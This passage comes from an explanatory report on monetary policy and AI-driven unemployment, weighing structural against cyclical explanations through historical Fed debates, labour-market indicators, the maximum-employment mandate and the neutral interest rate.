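But this is a weak objection to Cook because she was describing a boom. Both problems could occur together. Rate cuts after a crash might get the electricians back to work fairly quickly while coders displaced before the crash kept looking for work.

### Pay demands that lag behind productivity

The late 1990s are the most encouraging precedent. Growth in US output per hour rose from about 1.5 percent a year over the previous two decades to more than 2.5 percent. Unemployment fell from an average of 5.6 percent in 1995 to 4.0 percent in 2000, lower than most economists had thought possible without rising inflation. Yet inflation excluding food and energy fell from about 3 percent to a little under 2.5 percent. The natural rate of unemployment seemed to fall during a technology boom, whereas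 Cook's argument requires it to rise.

Laurence Ball and Robert Moffitt offered an explanation in *Productivity Growth and the Phillips Curve* (2001). Workers judge what pay rise is fair by their past rises, and they adjust this slowly when productivity growth speeds up. Suppose workers expect 2 percent inflation and are used to pay rising 1.5 percent faster than prices, so they ask for 3.5 percent. If productivity also grows by 1.5 percent, the labour cost of each unit of output rises by 2 percent. If productivity growth increases to 2.5 percent and pay demands stay the same, that cost rises by only 1 percent. Employers can then hire more people, and raise pay somewhat to attract them, before inflation exceeds 2 percent.

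If AI had this effect, the Fed could let unemployment fall below its usual estimates of the natural rate. The benefit is temporary, because workers eventually notice that they could ask for higher pay. It also depends on a large rise in productivity growth, and Fed staff economists had found only a small effect from AI.

The 1990s are also hard to apply to AI because slow-moving wages can push inflation either way. In Ball and Moffitt's account, firms could afford to raise pay faster than workers expected, and workers were slow to demand more, which kept inflation down. In the early years of the automation boom that Fornaro and Wolf describe, firms will employ everyone only at lower real pay, and wages are slow to adjust, which pushes inflation up. Whether AI helps or hurts the Fed here depends on whether it raises or lowers the pay employers are willing to offer. If AI mostly makes workers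 more productive at what they already do, the 1990s are a fair guide. If it mostly takes over their tasks and saves firms only a little money, the result is likely to be closer to what Cook feared.

### When each side is right

Whether rate cuts would reduce unemployment caused by AI depends mainly on how strong total spending is and whether displaced workers can do the jobs that more spending would create. American economists disagreed in 1961, and again around 2010, about whether more spending would reduce the unemployment of the time.

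| Total spending | Displaced workers | Likely effect of a rate cut |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Can move into the new jobs | Unemployment falls with little extra inflation |
| Weak | Mostly cannot | Some people find work, but inflation picks up while many are still searching |
| Strong | Can move into the new jobs | Unemployment falls a little sooner than it would have anyway |
| Strong | Mostly cannot | Mainly higher pay and prices, as Cook argued |

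Moving quickly to a new job can mean accepting much less money. The Citrini memo describes a product manager on $180,000 a year who searches for six months and then drives for Uber for $45,000. She is no longer unemployed, so she doesn't count as slack. Rate cuts might help keep people like her in work, but they wouldn't restore their old salaries.

AI may also compete with displaced workers for their next job. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) models a labor market in which AI systems apply for vacancies alongside people, and firms take the cheapest applicant who is good enough. In the model, AI adds between almost zero and 7.2 percentage points to unemployment, depending on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Where they buy a lot more, firms expand enough to keep people employed as well, and very cheap AI can then displace fewer workers than moderately cheap AI does. The model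 suggests that AI might fill most of the vacancies a rate cut creates, a possibility that neither Cook nor her critics allow for. The cut would then raise output without raising employment or wages much.

The table also leaves out the wage problem in Fornaro and Wolf's model. In that model, every worker can do any job that machines have not taken over, but the central bank still has to choose between jobs and stable prices for the first few years. Cook could therefore be right about the trade-off even if displaced workers already had the skills for other jobs. In that case, training would not help much, and a subsidy that made them cheaper to employ would be the better policy.

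## Could the Fed tell which kind of unemployment it faced?

The Fed probably could not tell quickly. Barr warned that structural and cyclical changes are hard to tell apart as they happen, and that some parts of the labour market might be changing structurally while others were not. The most useful statistics arrive late, and AI could distort several of them. Twice since 1960, senior Fed officials have blamed structural causes for unemployment that later fell a long way with little inflation. In the 1970s policymakers made the opposite mistake, and inflation passed 10 percent.

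### What each indicator would show

| Indicator | If spending is too weak | If workers don't match the jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Fall as unemployment rises | Hold up as unemployment rises |
| Pay | Grows more slowly almost everywhere | Grows faster where workers are scarce, and slower where AI has displaced them |
| Inflation | Drops below what people expected | Holds steady, then rises if the Fed adds to spending |
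| Spread of job losses | Most occupations | Mainly the occupations that AI affects |
| Length of unemployment | Longer for nearly everyone until hiring recovers | Longer for displaced workers even when hiring is strong |

Economists plot vacancies against unemployment on a graph called the Beveridge curve. In an ordinary slump, vacancies fall, unemployment rises and the economy moves along the curve. If unemployment rises but vacancies do not fall, the curve seems to have shifted outward, which is the classic sign of a mismatch between workers and jobs. But vacancies often recover before hiring does, so the curve can shift for a few years and then move back. AI could also make a structural problem look like a slump. If employers stop advertising junior posts because software does the work, vacancies fall and unemployment rises even though customers are not spending less.

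Rising pay should indicate a shortage of workers, but average pay can also rise when the mix of workers changes. Suppose a firm pays 90 people $1,000 a week each and 10 juniors $500 each. If AI replaces the juniors, average pay rises by about 5 percent even though nobody got a raise. An official who looked only at the average might think workers had become scarce.

Inflation is the most direct test, because economists define the natural rate by how inflation behaves. But many other things also affect prices. Tariffs and data-centre spending could keep inflation high even with plenty of slack in the economy, and cheaper production could keep it low even with none.

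Job losses among coders but not nurses would look structural, but ordinary recessions also affect some occupations more than others, and builders and factory workers tend to suffer most. The statistics also classify unemployed people by their last job, so a coder who drives for Uber for a month and then quits counts as an unemployed driver. A count of unemployed coders also leaves out graduates who have never had a job, because they have no previous occupation.

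The result also depends on which groups are compared. Kaymak found a link with AI by comparing occupations. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared new graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, and found no significant rise in new graduates' relative unemployment in the summer of 2026. These findings could both be right. Kaymak's period also begins in late 2022, when the Fed was raising interest rates quickly, so AI was not the only thing that changed.

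Long spells of unemployment suggest that people can't do the jobs on offer, but they also follow any deep recession. If the people who have searched longest give up, the average spell gets shorter even as the problem gets worse. In November the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reported that the long-term unemployment rate had been stable for over a year. But in most age and education groups, it found, long-term job seekers made up a larger share of the unemployed than before the pandemic. Either mismatch or slow hiring could explain that larger share.

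Layoffs usually give one of the earliest warnings of a recession, but AI might raise unemployment without layoffs. Barr described a labour market in which employers were creating almost no jobs and firing few people. If hiring slowed further, unemployment would rise slowly while claims for jobless benefits stayed low, partly because people looking for a first job usually can't claim. The Fed would notice the rise late, and would still not know whether employers were hiring less because they needed fewer junior workers or because they lacked customers.

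### Martin and Heller, 1961

Cook's argument is very close to one that William McChesney Martin, then the Fed's chairman, made to Congress in March 1961. Martin said that unemployment was largely structural. According to TIME's *The Economy* (1961), he blamed technological change and said the problem was concentrated among semiskilled and unskilled workers in farming, mining, transport and manufacturing. He wanted programmes such as retraining that would "take into account the who, the where and the why of unemployment", and he warned that a massive stimulus would be inflationary.

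Walter Heller, who chaired President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, blamed weak demand. His council's tables showed that unemployment had risen by similar amounts between 1957 and 1960 in a range of industries, whatever their technology. Heller thought the government should not tighten policy until unemployment fell to 4 percent. Kennedy called the two men to the White House, where they agreed that unemployment was partly structural and partly cyclical. They were probably right, but they still had not established how much stimulus was safe.

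A year later Murray Wernick, a Fed economist, set out the structural explanation of unemployment for Congress in *Some Aspects of Structural Unemployment* (1962). Manufacturers had cut more than two million production jobs since 1953, about one in six, while raising output by about a fifth. Industrial production was close to a record in February 1962, yet factories employed 600,000 fewer people than when the recession began in 1960. The laid-off workers were mostly men with families to support, and they tended to spend a long time looking for work. Wernick concluded that structural unemployment had risen, though he admitted that the statistics couldn't show what had become of the displaced workers. He also warned that extra demand might draw new people into the labour force and leave the long-term unemployed without work.

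Demand then grew strongly, helped by a large tax cut in 1964 and later by the Vietnam War. The official unemployment rate fell from an average of 6.7 percent in 1961 to 4.5 percent in 1965, while consumer price inflation rose only from 1.0 to 1.6 percent. By 1966 manufacturers employed more people than they had in 1953. Most of the unemployment that Martin had called structural had responded to spending.

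Retraining can't explain much of the fall in unemployment. Killingsworth (1979), who thought Heller's council had neglected structural problems, pointed out that the council sought a $13 billion tax cut when the main training programme had about $130 million. But the outcome didn't fully vindicate Heller either, because inflation reached 2.9 percent in 1966, when unemployment dropped below 4 percent, and 5.5 percent in 1969.

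### Kocherlakota's change of mind

Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Minneapolis Fed, made an argument similar to Martin's in his August 2010 speech *Inside the FOMC*. Unemployment was 9.5 percent, inflation was about 1 percent and the policy rate was close to zero. The vacancy rate had risen by about 20 percent over the previous year, but unemployment had also risen slightly. Kocherlakota calculated that, on the old Beveridge curve, that vacancy rate would have meant unemployment of about 6.5 percent. He attributed the other three percentage points to mismatch, and said the Fed had no means to "transform construction workers into manufacturing workers".

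He concluded that most of the existing unemployment was mismatch, but his own figures don't support that. Three percentage points is about a third of the 9.5 percent unemployment rate, although it is around two thirds of the rise since the end of 2007. The shortage of vacancies was a simpler reason to doubt his conclusion. Kocherlakota (2011) gave an unemployment rate of 9.4 percent and a vacancy rate of 2.3 percent for December 2010. Even if employers had filled every vacancy overnight, roughly three quarters of the unemployed would still have been out of work.

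Lazear and Spletzer (2012), in *The United States Labor Market*, found no structural change that could explain the rise in unemployment. The NBER's *The U.S. Labor Market* (2013) summarises their evidence. Almost all of the increase came from higher unemployment within industries, and the industries that suffered most also recovered most. Construction accounted for 19.4 percent of the rise in national unemployment and 21.5 percent of the later fall. Mismatch between occupations grew in the recession but had already fallen below its earlier level. Retraining builders as nurses or teachers would not have found them jobs straight away, because even the industries with low unemployment had more job seekers than they needed. Lazear and Spletzer did not explain the large share of long-term unemployment or the shift in the Beveridge curve.

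Athanasios Orphanides, a former governor of Cyprus's central bank, was not persuaded. In his *Discussion of "The United States Labor Market"* (2012), he asked how anyone could tell whether the shift in the curve was temporary, and complained that the paper hardly mentioned inflation. He argued that a great deal of slack should have slowed inflation noticeably, and it hadn't. He would not rule out that estimates of the natural rate were two percentage points too low.

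This was a sensible use of the most direct indicator, but it seems to have pointed the wrong way. The Phillips curve may have been too flat for slack to show up clearly in prices. With four points of slack, inflation is 1.2 points below expectations if the curve's slope, k, is 0.3, but only 0.4 points below if k is 0.1. A change in oil prices could easily hide the smaller effect.

By then Kocherlakota had begun to change his mind. In *Better Policy through Better Communication* (2013), he said that inflation had come in well below his forecast, and that researchers now attributed perhaps 1 to 1.5 percentage points of the rise in unemployment to structural causes. In *Two Kinds of Monetary Policymaking Errors* (2016), he admitted that his fears about mismatch had been "largely misplaced". Inflation had been below 2 percent since early 2012, and unemployment had fallen to about 5 percent. Unemployment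 averaged 3.7 percent in 2019, with inflation still below target. Some of the mismatch may have been real in 2010 and faded as people changed jobs, but the Fed had room for more stimulus throughout.

Kocherlakota's mistake may not have led to many lost jobs. He thinks the rest of the committee overrode his forecast. He blames the committee's slow progress on a lack of ambition, because in late 2010 the typical member was content for unemployment to be about 7 percent three years later, even while expecting inflation of only 1.5 percent. His 2010 prediction that unemployment would stay above 8 percent into 2012 came true, but either mismatch or timid policy could explain the slow recovery.

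### The opposite mistake

Heller's 1961 figure of 4 percent was a reasonable target when unemployment was nearly 7 percent, but it became dangerous once the economy reached it. *Monetary Policy Mistakes and the Evolution of Inflation Expectations* (Orphanides and Williams, 2009) compares the natural rates that officials believed in at the time with later estimates by the Congressional Budget Office. The two differed by an average of 1.2 percentage points from the mid-1960s to the end of the 1970s, and officials usually put the natural rate too low. Herbert Stein, one of President Nixon's economic advisers, later called the belief in 4 percent his council's biggest mistake.

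After the recessions of 1970 and the mid-1970s, policymakers pushed unemployment back towards its earlier level, and both times inflation rose sharply. Economists often recommend the Taylor rule, which sets interest rates according to inflation and how far output is from its potential. But following it would not have prevented the policy mistake. In *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, Orphanides (2000) applied the rule to the data officials had in the 1970s and got much the same policy as the one that failed.

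Consumer price inflation averaged 11.3 percent in 1979, and unemployment was 5.8 percent, higher than in 1965. To bring inflation down, the Fed then raised interest rates so far that unemployment reached 10.8 percent at the end of 1982.

The wrong natural rate explains only part of this. In the Phillips curve used earlier, with k at 0.3, an error of 1.2 points adds about 0.4 points to inflation each year, or less than 4 points in a decade. Orphanides and Williams also found that the errors could not account for the whole episode. Oil price jumps and other supply shocks added to inflation, and people gradually stopped believing it would come down. In the early 1970s, professional forecasters' predictions of the next year's inflation stayed fairly steady even when current inflation jumped about. By the end of the decade, their predictions moved almost one for one with current inflation.

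### Which mistake costs more?

Suppose again that unemployment has risen from 4.3 to 5.5 percent, and the Fed doesn't know whether the natural rate is 4.2 or 5.5 percent.

| The Fed's choice for two years | If the natural rate is 4.2 percent | If the natural rate is 5.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Holds unemployment at 5.5 percent | About 2.2 million people needlessly out of work; inflation falls by about 0.8 points | No mistake |
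| Brings unemployment down to 4.2 percent | No mistake | About 2.2 million more people in work for now; inflation rises by about 0.8 points |

These figures assume backward-looking expectations, as in the earlier example, so the gain in jobs in the bottom right-hand corner is only temporary.

The changes in inflation are the same size, so which error is worse depends a lot on where inflation starts. In 2010 it was about 1 percent. If Kocherlakota's diagnosis had been right and the Fed had ignored it, an extra 0.8 points would have taken inflation to roughly where the Fed wanted it. In August 2026 inflation was 3.4 percent, so the same error would take it further from the Fed's target, while too much caution would at least bring it closer. Too much caution was also harder to correct in 2010, because the policy rate could hardly go any lower.

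The table omits the lasting harm of long unemployment. People who spend years out of work lose skills and contacts, and some never go back, so cyclical unemployment that the Fed neglects can become structural. The table also omits the risk that people come to expect high inflation to persist, which Cook had stressed and which is unusually serious in late 2026.

### Cutting in steps

A rate cut can help even if unemployment isn't entirely cyclical, as one participant pointed out in the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* (2012) of Lazear and Spletzer's paper. The Fed could cut a little, watch pay and inflation, and cut again only if neither picked up. But Kocherlakota reckoned that monetary policy takes one to two years to work, so the Fed might make several more cuts before inflation revealed a mistake.

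In 2012 he proposed that the Fed commit in advance to keeping its policy rate near zero at least until unemployment fell below 5.5 percent, provided it expected inflation in two years' time to be no higher than 2.25 percent. If either threshold were crossed, the Fed would discuss raising rates but would not have to raise them. The FOMC adopted a version of this idea that December. This approach let the Fed find out how low unemployment could go without first settling the argument about mismatch. A similar promise would be harder to make in 2026 because inflation is so far above target.

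Orphanides prefers a rule that leaves out the natural rate altogether:

change in the policy rate = α(π − π*) + βΔu

Here π is the inflation outlook, π* is the 2 percent target and Δu is the change in unemployment. α is positive and β is negative, so the Fed raises rates when the inflation outlook is above target and cuts them when unemployment is rising. As an illustration, suppose α is 0.5 and β is −1. If unemployment rises by 1.2 points in a year and the inflation outlook is 3.4 percent, the rule gives 0.7 − 1.2, a cut of half a point. If unemployment then stays at its new level and the inflation outlook doesn't improve, the rule gives a rise of 0.7 points the following year. Under this rule, the Fed softens the shock but doesn't try to return unemployment to its old level.

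In Orphanides and Williams's simulations, a rule like this would have kept inflation under control in the 1970s, even with a wrong estimate of the natural rate. It would be less suitable if AI raised unemployment year after year, because each increase would lead to another rate cut until inflation was high enough to outweigh the rise in unemployment.

### How much do the false alarms count?

Martin and Kocherlakota were trying to explain high unemployment after a recession, when inflation was about 1 percent. Some of that unemployment was almost certainly cyclical. Cook was describing a possible future rise in unemployment during a boom, and she spoke when unemployment was close to estimates of its natural rate and inflation was well above target. Martin's and Kocherlakota's mistakes are therefore a poor guide to whether her scenario could happen. They would be a much better guide if a Fed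 official called unemployment structural during an AI slump with low inflation.

The 1961 dispute is the more awkward precedent for Cook because it was also about technology. Wernick thought the loss of factory jobs was unprecedented in American history because overall employment was rising. He was right that machines had replaced many workers, but stronger demand still created jobs for most of the unemployed. Likewise, evidence that AI has displaced workers would not be enough to show that the economy had no slack.

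However, machines in the 1960s could not do the new jobs of that decade. If AI can also compete for the jobs that a rate cut creates, neither precedent shows what would happen. The ratio of unemployed people to vacancies, which counted against Kocherlakota, has also changed. At the end of 2010 there were about four unemployed people for every vacancy, so mismatch could not have been the main problem. When Cook spoke there was nearly one vacancy for every unemployed person, so mismatch could account for a much larger share of unemployment.

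In 1962 Wernick wished for a way to follow people as they move between work and unemployment. Researchers now have one, and Kaymak used it. But to learn why workers in exposed occupations were taking longer to find jobs, the Fed would also need to know whether employers had suitable vacancies for them and whether pay was rising in the occupations they were trying to enter.

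## What would the maximum-employment mandate require of the Fed?

The mandate calls for a rate cut if AI pushes unemployment above its natural rate while inflation is under control, but not if AI raises the natural rate itself. The FOMC's definition of maximum employment already allows for the kind of unemployment Cook described, so the Fed could meet its legal goal with two million more people out of work.

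### What Congress wrote

Congress added the mandate to the Federal Reserve Act in November 1977. The U.S. Code's *Maintenance of long run growth of monetary and credit aggregates* (2021) requires the Fed to keep the long-run growth of money and lending "commensurate with the economy's long run potential to increase production", in order to promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". The Fed now steers an interest rate instead of the amounts of money and lending. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* explains that officials speak of a dual mandate because they expect moderate long-term rates to follow if they achieve the other two goals.

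Congress did not define maximum employment or rank it against the Fed's other goals. Senator Hubert Humphrey wanted the law to set explicit employment goals and provide government jobs if the country missed them (Richmond Fed, 2011). The Humphrey–Hawkins Act of 1978 set a national goal of 4 percent unemployment by 1983, but it did not require the Fed to meet that goal, and unemployment averaged 9.6 percent in 1983. Humphrey's job guarantee, which never became law, would have been a nonmonetary policy of the sort Cook now recommends.

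### The FOMC's definition

The FOMC has published its interpretation of the mandate since 2012. The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) defines maximum employment as "the highest level of employment that can be achieved on a ..." while prices are stable. A boom that employs everyone for a year but then raises inflation to 6 percent would not meet this definition.

The FOMC adds that maximum employment is "not directly measurable". Statisticians can count the people who have jobs, but not the people who could have jobs without inflation rising. The level also changes "owing largely to nonmonetary factors". It would rise if a new website helped nurses find vacancies in half the time, and fall if AI left coders searching for longer. The FOMC therefore sets no target for employment and relies on estimates that it expects to revise. It sets a target for inflation because monetary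 policy largely determines inflation in the long run.

This wording dates from August 2025. The committee unanimously reaffirmed it unchanged in January 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee reaffirms its "Statement on Longer-Run Goals"* (2026), and the Fed reprinted it in its July report to Congress. The wording could change soon, as the FOMC reconsiders the Statement every January. Warsh opened a review in June that might reshape how the Fed makes decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Warsh kicks off new Fed era with sweeping review* (2026). Irwin reported that one of Warsh's task forces will make recommendations on AI and monetary policy by the end of the year.

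In 2025 the FOMC revised its policy strategy statement and removed a phrase that would have mattered for its response to AI. From 2020 the committee had said it would respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum, so low unemployment was not in itself a reason to raise rates. A blog post, *The FOMC's new policy strategy statement is an improvement*, supports the change. The FOMC still accepts, however, that employment can exceed its estimate of the maximum without necessarily endangering price stability.

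### When more unemployment is acceptable

In the earlier example, unemployment rises to 5.5 percent. If the natural rate is still 4.2 percent, employment is below its maximum. If the natural rate has also risen to 5.5 percent, employment is at its maximum and the Fed has met this half of its mandate, even though the people out of work are just as badly off as in the first case.

Cook said in February that policymakers would face "tradeoffs between unemployment and inflation". Under the FOMC's definition, the Fed's two legal goals conflict only if unemployment is above its natural rate while inflation is above 2 percent. If the extra unemployment contains no slack, there is no employment shortfall to weigh against inflation, so the tradeoff Cook described isn't quite a conflict between those goals, and the Fed has no duty to cut rates. Cook may have meant that the public would still want lower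 unemployment and that the Fed would have to refuse.

The definition is less convenient for the Fed when displaced workers stop looking for work. They no longer count as unemployed, but the goal Congress set is maximum employment, not a low unemployment rate. If many of them would return for a suitable job, and could do so without adding to inflation, employment is still below its maximum. The FOMC says it considers a wide range of indicators, so it could hardly ignore these workers.

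The word "largely" in "largely to nonmonetary factors" leaves room for monetary policy to affect maximum employment too. If the Fed mistakes a slump for a structural change and lets the slump drag on, the lasting harm to the unemployed can lower maximum employment. That mistake would then make the Fed's goal easier to meet.

### When the goals conflict

When its employment and inflation goals conflict, the FOMC promises "a balanced approach" that weighs how far each is from its goal and how long each might take to return. Suppose a tariff has pushed inflation to 3 percent, but the effect should fade within a year, while high unemployment looks likely to last three years. This approach would then favour a rate cut. It would favour a rate rise if unemployment were only slightly too high and inflation were far above target and spreading.

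The committee assigns no weights to employment and price stability, so what the mandate requires depends partly on who is voting. Wong and Woods (2026) reported in *New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh isn't as focused on employment* that Warsh seemed to be leaning towards price stability and away from treating the two goals as equal.

Economists often describe such choices with a loss function, a formula that adds up the harm from missing each goal. A simple one is

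loss = (π − 2)² + (u − u*)²

Here π is inflation, u is unemployment and u* is its natural rate. Because the misses are squared, a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. The FOMC has not adopted this formula, and the equal weights are an assumption.

Suppose people expect inflation of 3.4 percent, the figure for August 2026, and unemployment is 5.5 percent. The Fed can leave it there or cut rates until it is 4.2 percent. With the Phillips curve used earlier, where each point of slack lowers inflation by 0.3 points, the losses after a year are:

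| The Fed's choice | Loss if the natural rate is 4.2 percent | Loss if the natural rate is 5.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves unemployment at 5.5 percent | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Brings unemployment down to 4.2 percent | 2.0 | 4.9 |

Cutting rates when the extra unemployment is structural produces the loss of 4.9. Inflation rises to about 3.8 percent, 1.8 percentage points above target, which adds 3.2 to the loss. Unemployment is 1.3 points below its natural rate, which adds 1.7.

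A cut is slightly better if the natural rate of unemployment is 4.2 percent but far worse if it is 5.5 percent. To minimise the expected loss, the Fed should cut only if it is about 80 percent sure that the natural rate is still 4.2 percent. If people expected inflation of 2 percent instead, being 50 percent sure would be enough. Five years of high inflation have therefore made the Fed's ignorance about AI much more harmful to the unemployed.

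The Fed could also choose something in between. If it knew that the natural rate was 4.2 percent, the best unemployment rate under the formula would be about 4.6 percent, because a little slack helps bring inflation down. If it knew that the natural rate was 5.5 percent, the best rate would be about 5.9 percent. The Fed would then be raising interest rates after AI had put people out of work, but it would still be following its mandate.

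The formula treats unemployment below the natural rate as harmful in itself, which is hard to defend because the people concerned have jobs. The "shortfalls" wording of 2020 fits more naturally with counting only unemployment above the natural rate and measuring the harm of cutting too much through inflation. The Fed would then need to be only about 60 percent sure before cutting, or less than 10 percent sure if expected inflation were 2 percent. But the calculation covers only one year. If higher inflation raises inflation expectations, the harm from a mistaken cut keeps growing, so a calculation over a longer period would support more caution.

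### What Cook said she would do

At Stanford in May, Cook was more specific about her own plans. Inflation was then an estimated 3.8 percent and unemployment 4.3 percent. She saw elevated risks to both goals, with inflation the greater risk, and favoured holding the policy rate steady. She expected inflation to start falling without a rate rise and the labour market to stay stable without a cut. She was prepared to raise rates if inflation didn't fall "in a timely manner" and to lower them if the labour market deteriorated.

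She didn't say what would count as deterioration, and her February argument makes that omission important. In the same speech she mentioned two threats to jobs. One was weaker demand because of the conflict in the Middle East, which a rate cut could counter. The other was that AI might destroy jobs before it created new ones, and by her own reasoning a cut might then mostly add to inflation. Her statements are most consistent if she would cut when job losses came with signs of slack, such as slowing pay, and hesitate if unemployment rose without them.

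So far she has had to act only on the inflation half of that promise. In July she still voted to hold rates to give recent trends more time, according to Campbell's *Fed's Cook ready to hike rates 'if necessary'* (2026). She voted for the September rise, then dissented in October because she wanted another while most of the committee preferred to wait. This was her first dissent on monetary policy, according to 杨's *美联储理事库克为10月异见投票辩护* (2026). Part of her defence was that if the Fed fell behind, it might later need larger rises that would hurt households unnecessarily.

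Cook has also become less willing to wait for inflation to pass. Saphir reported her saying in October that the Fed used to "look through" supply shocks, because higher rates can't produce oil or end a war but can put people out of work. She now thought a different response might sometimes be best. She was less confident that inflation would return to target on its own, which weakens the case for putting employment first under the balanced approach.

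The Fed has not yet had to weigh a clear employment shortfall against inflation. In the September *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, Warsh (2026) put unemployment at about 4.1 percent and said the labour side of the mandate was "in good shape". That rate is slightly below officials' February estimate of the natural rate.

### Could the definition excuse inaction?

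An official who doesn't want to cut rates can always say that the natural rate of unemployment has risen, and nobody can prove otherwise for some time. AI makes this more tempting because it is a plausible cause and the evidence is slow to arrive. Kocherlakota appears to have been sincere when he blamed unemployment on a mismatch between workers and jobs in 2010, but if the Fed had followed his advice, it would have left people out of work while believing it was meeting its mandate.

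A fixed number would remove that excuse, but policymakers who kept to 4 percent in the 1970s helped cause a worse problem, high inflation. Transparency is a better remedy. FOMC members publish their estimates of long-run unemployment, so if the median jumped from 4.2 to 5.5 percent just as layoffs rose, everyone could see it and ask why. Critics could also compare the median with the Congressional Budget Office's own estimate.

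Inflation is normally another check on officials who insist that there is no slack, because they lose that excuse if inflation then drops below target. This check is weak in late 2026 because so much else is pushing prices up, so the objection has more force now than it would have had in 2019.

### New graduates and the national average

Unemployment can rise sharply in a small group with little effect on the national rate. Suppose two million recent graduates are in the labour force and their unemployment rate doubles from 5 to 10 percent. Another 100,000 people are then unemployed, but the national rate rises by only about 0.06 percentage points, too little to show up reliably in a monthly survey.

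The 2020 Statement described maximum employment as a "broad-based and inclusive goal", which gave officials some reason to care about who was out of work. The current version says that achieving maximum employment "fosters broad-based economic opportunities", so breadth is now an expected benefit of the goal rather than part of it. The Fed would therefore have a stronger case for ignoring the graduates today than in 2021.

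The Fed cannot set a separate interest rate for graduates. Graduate unemployment can still give early warning of a slump, because employers often stop hiring beginners before they lay off experienced staff. But if the cause is software that does junior work, the remedy must come from outside the Fed. Reuters noted in its report on the Bostic interview that jobless benefits and retraining are traditionally matters for elected officials.

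### Answering to Congress

Some members of Congress think it is unreasonable to hold the Fed responsible for employment at all. In May 2026 the House Financial Services Committee considered H.R. 5396, a bill that would leave price stability as the Fed's only goal. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Mandate* (2026) sets out the case for it. The Fed has one main tool, which controls inflation over the medium term but cannot change employment in the long run. Congress could also judge the Fed's performance more easily, by checking whether inflation was on target.

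The researchers also give the main reply, that temporary effects on jobs can last a long time. In the Fed's model, tight policy can hold employment below its maximum for several years. There is also little sign that a single goal produces better results. Inflation averaged 2.1 percent in the United States from 2000 to 2020 and 1.7 percent in the eurozone, where price stability comes first. From 2021 to 2025, the averages were 4.5 and 4.2 percent, respectively.

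The bill would make no difference in the case Cook described in February. If AI raises the natural rate of unemployment, a central bank should not try to push unemployment back down, with or without an employment mandate. The bill would also matter little in an AI slump with low inflation, because either mandate would call for rate cuts. The employment goal matters most when AI layoffs cause real slack while something else keeps inflation high. A central bank with only a price mandate might then keep rates up until inflation was clearly falling, whereas the Fed would also have to weigh the lost jobs.

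## Does the AI boom leave room for lower interest rates?

The AI boom probably doesn't leave room for lower interest rates in late 2026, and perhaps won't later either. Cook also said in February that AI investment may have pushed up the neutral rate, so a policy rate that used to restrain the economy might no longer do so. Before he became the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh argued that AI would lower inflation and so allow lower rates. Since then, inflation has risen to almost twice the Fed's target, and the Fed has raised rates.

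### Why data centres could raise the neutral rate

Suppose an economy with full employment can produce $100 of goods and services a day. At an interest rate of 1 percent after inflation, households and the government want to spend $80 and firms want to invest $20. Spending matches what the economy can produce, so 1 percent is the neutral rate. Then firms want to invest $22 because they need data centres and chips. At the same interest rate, total spending would be $102, but the economy can produce only $100, so prices would rise. If each percentage point increase in the interest rate cuts spending by $2, the neutral rate is now 2 percent.

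The extra demand could last for years. Cook said at Stanford in May that companies had announced more than $1.5 trillion of data-centre plans and had carried out only a small part of them. She thought firms might later invest in robotics too.

Cook said in February that the neutral rate might fall again once the productivity gains arrived more fully, but she didn't explain why. In this example, once firms have built their data centres, investment can drop back towards $20. By then the economy can produce more than $100, so it may take a lower interest rate to get people to buy it all.

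Her other reason the neutral rate might fall is a shift of income towards the well-off, who save more of each extra dollar. If $4 of the $100 moves from people who would have spent 95 cents of each dollar to people who spend 45 cents, spending falls by $2. The well-off put what they don't spend into bank deposits, bonds and shares, which makes more money available to lend, but firms sell less unless somebody borrows that money and spends it. A lower interest rate encourages borrowing. With the same numbers as before, the neutral rate falls by one point, which would cancel the effect of the data centres.

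That is a larger shift of income than the three-point shift in Fornaro and Wolf's example. It would also probably come later than the investment. While the boom lasts, rising share prices may even encourage the well-off to spend more.

### When is a policy rate of 3.9 percent low?

The FOMC's range for the policy rate is 3.75 to 4 percent, with a midpoint of about 3.9 percent. Whether that restrains spending depends on the neutral rate and on the inflation people expect. A firm that borrows at 3.9 percent and expects its own prices to rise by 2 percent pays 1.9 percent after inflation. If it expects them to rise by 3.8 percent, it pays about 0.1 percent.

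| Expected inflation | Policy rate after inflation | Effect if the neutral rate is 1 percent after inflation | Effect if the neutral rate is 2 percent after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.9 percent | Restrains spending | Close to neutral |
| 3.8 percent | 0.1 percent | Stimulates spending | Stimulates it strongly |

Two officials could therefore agree on everything in the news and still disagree about whether to cut. If the neutral rate is still 1 percent and people trust the Fed to return inflation to 2 percent, the Fed could cut by almost a percentage point before policy starts to stimulate the economy. In the other three cases, it has almost no room to cut, or none.

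Officials cannot observe the neutral rate, but they can look at how the economy responds to the policy rate. In *In Our Time*, his August speech at the Jackson Hole conference, Warsh (2026) said he would be "hard pressed to describe broad financial conditions as restrictive". The policy rate was then a quarter of a point lower than it is now. Banks were lending to businesses on fairly easy terms, and companies with weak credit paid little more to borrow than the government did. Investment in equipment and intangibles such as software had grown by about 9 percent in a year, and he thought AI accounted for more than half of this year's growth in capital spending. He also said that housing and agriculture were under strain. This mix is roughly what one would expect if AI had raised the neutral rate. Data centres are profitable enough to go ahead at current rates, while families put off buying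 a house.

### Warsh's case for lower rates

In late 2025, while he was seeking the Fed's top job, Warsh wrote in The Wall Street Journal that AI would be a "significant disinflationary force", according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*. If the same workers and machines can produce more, the economy can grow faster without inflation, and the Fed has more room to lower rates.

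Growth in total spending is roughly growth in output plus inflation. If spending grows by 5 percent a year and the economy can produce 2 percent more each year, prices rise by 3 percent. If AI raises the growth of output to 3 percent and spending still grows by 5 percent, inflation falls to 2 percent.

But the example works only if spending grows no faster than before. If the AI investment boom raises spending growth to 6 percent, inflation returns to 3 percent even with the productivity gain. If the boom comes before the productivity gain, while output is still growing by 2 percent, inflation is 4 percent. Warsh's colleagues have questioned his case on how large the productivity gain will be, when it will come, and how it will affect investment.

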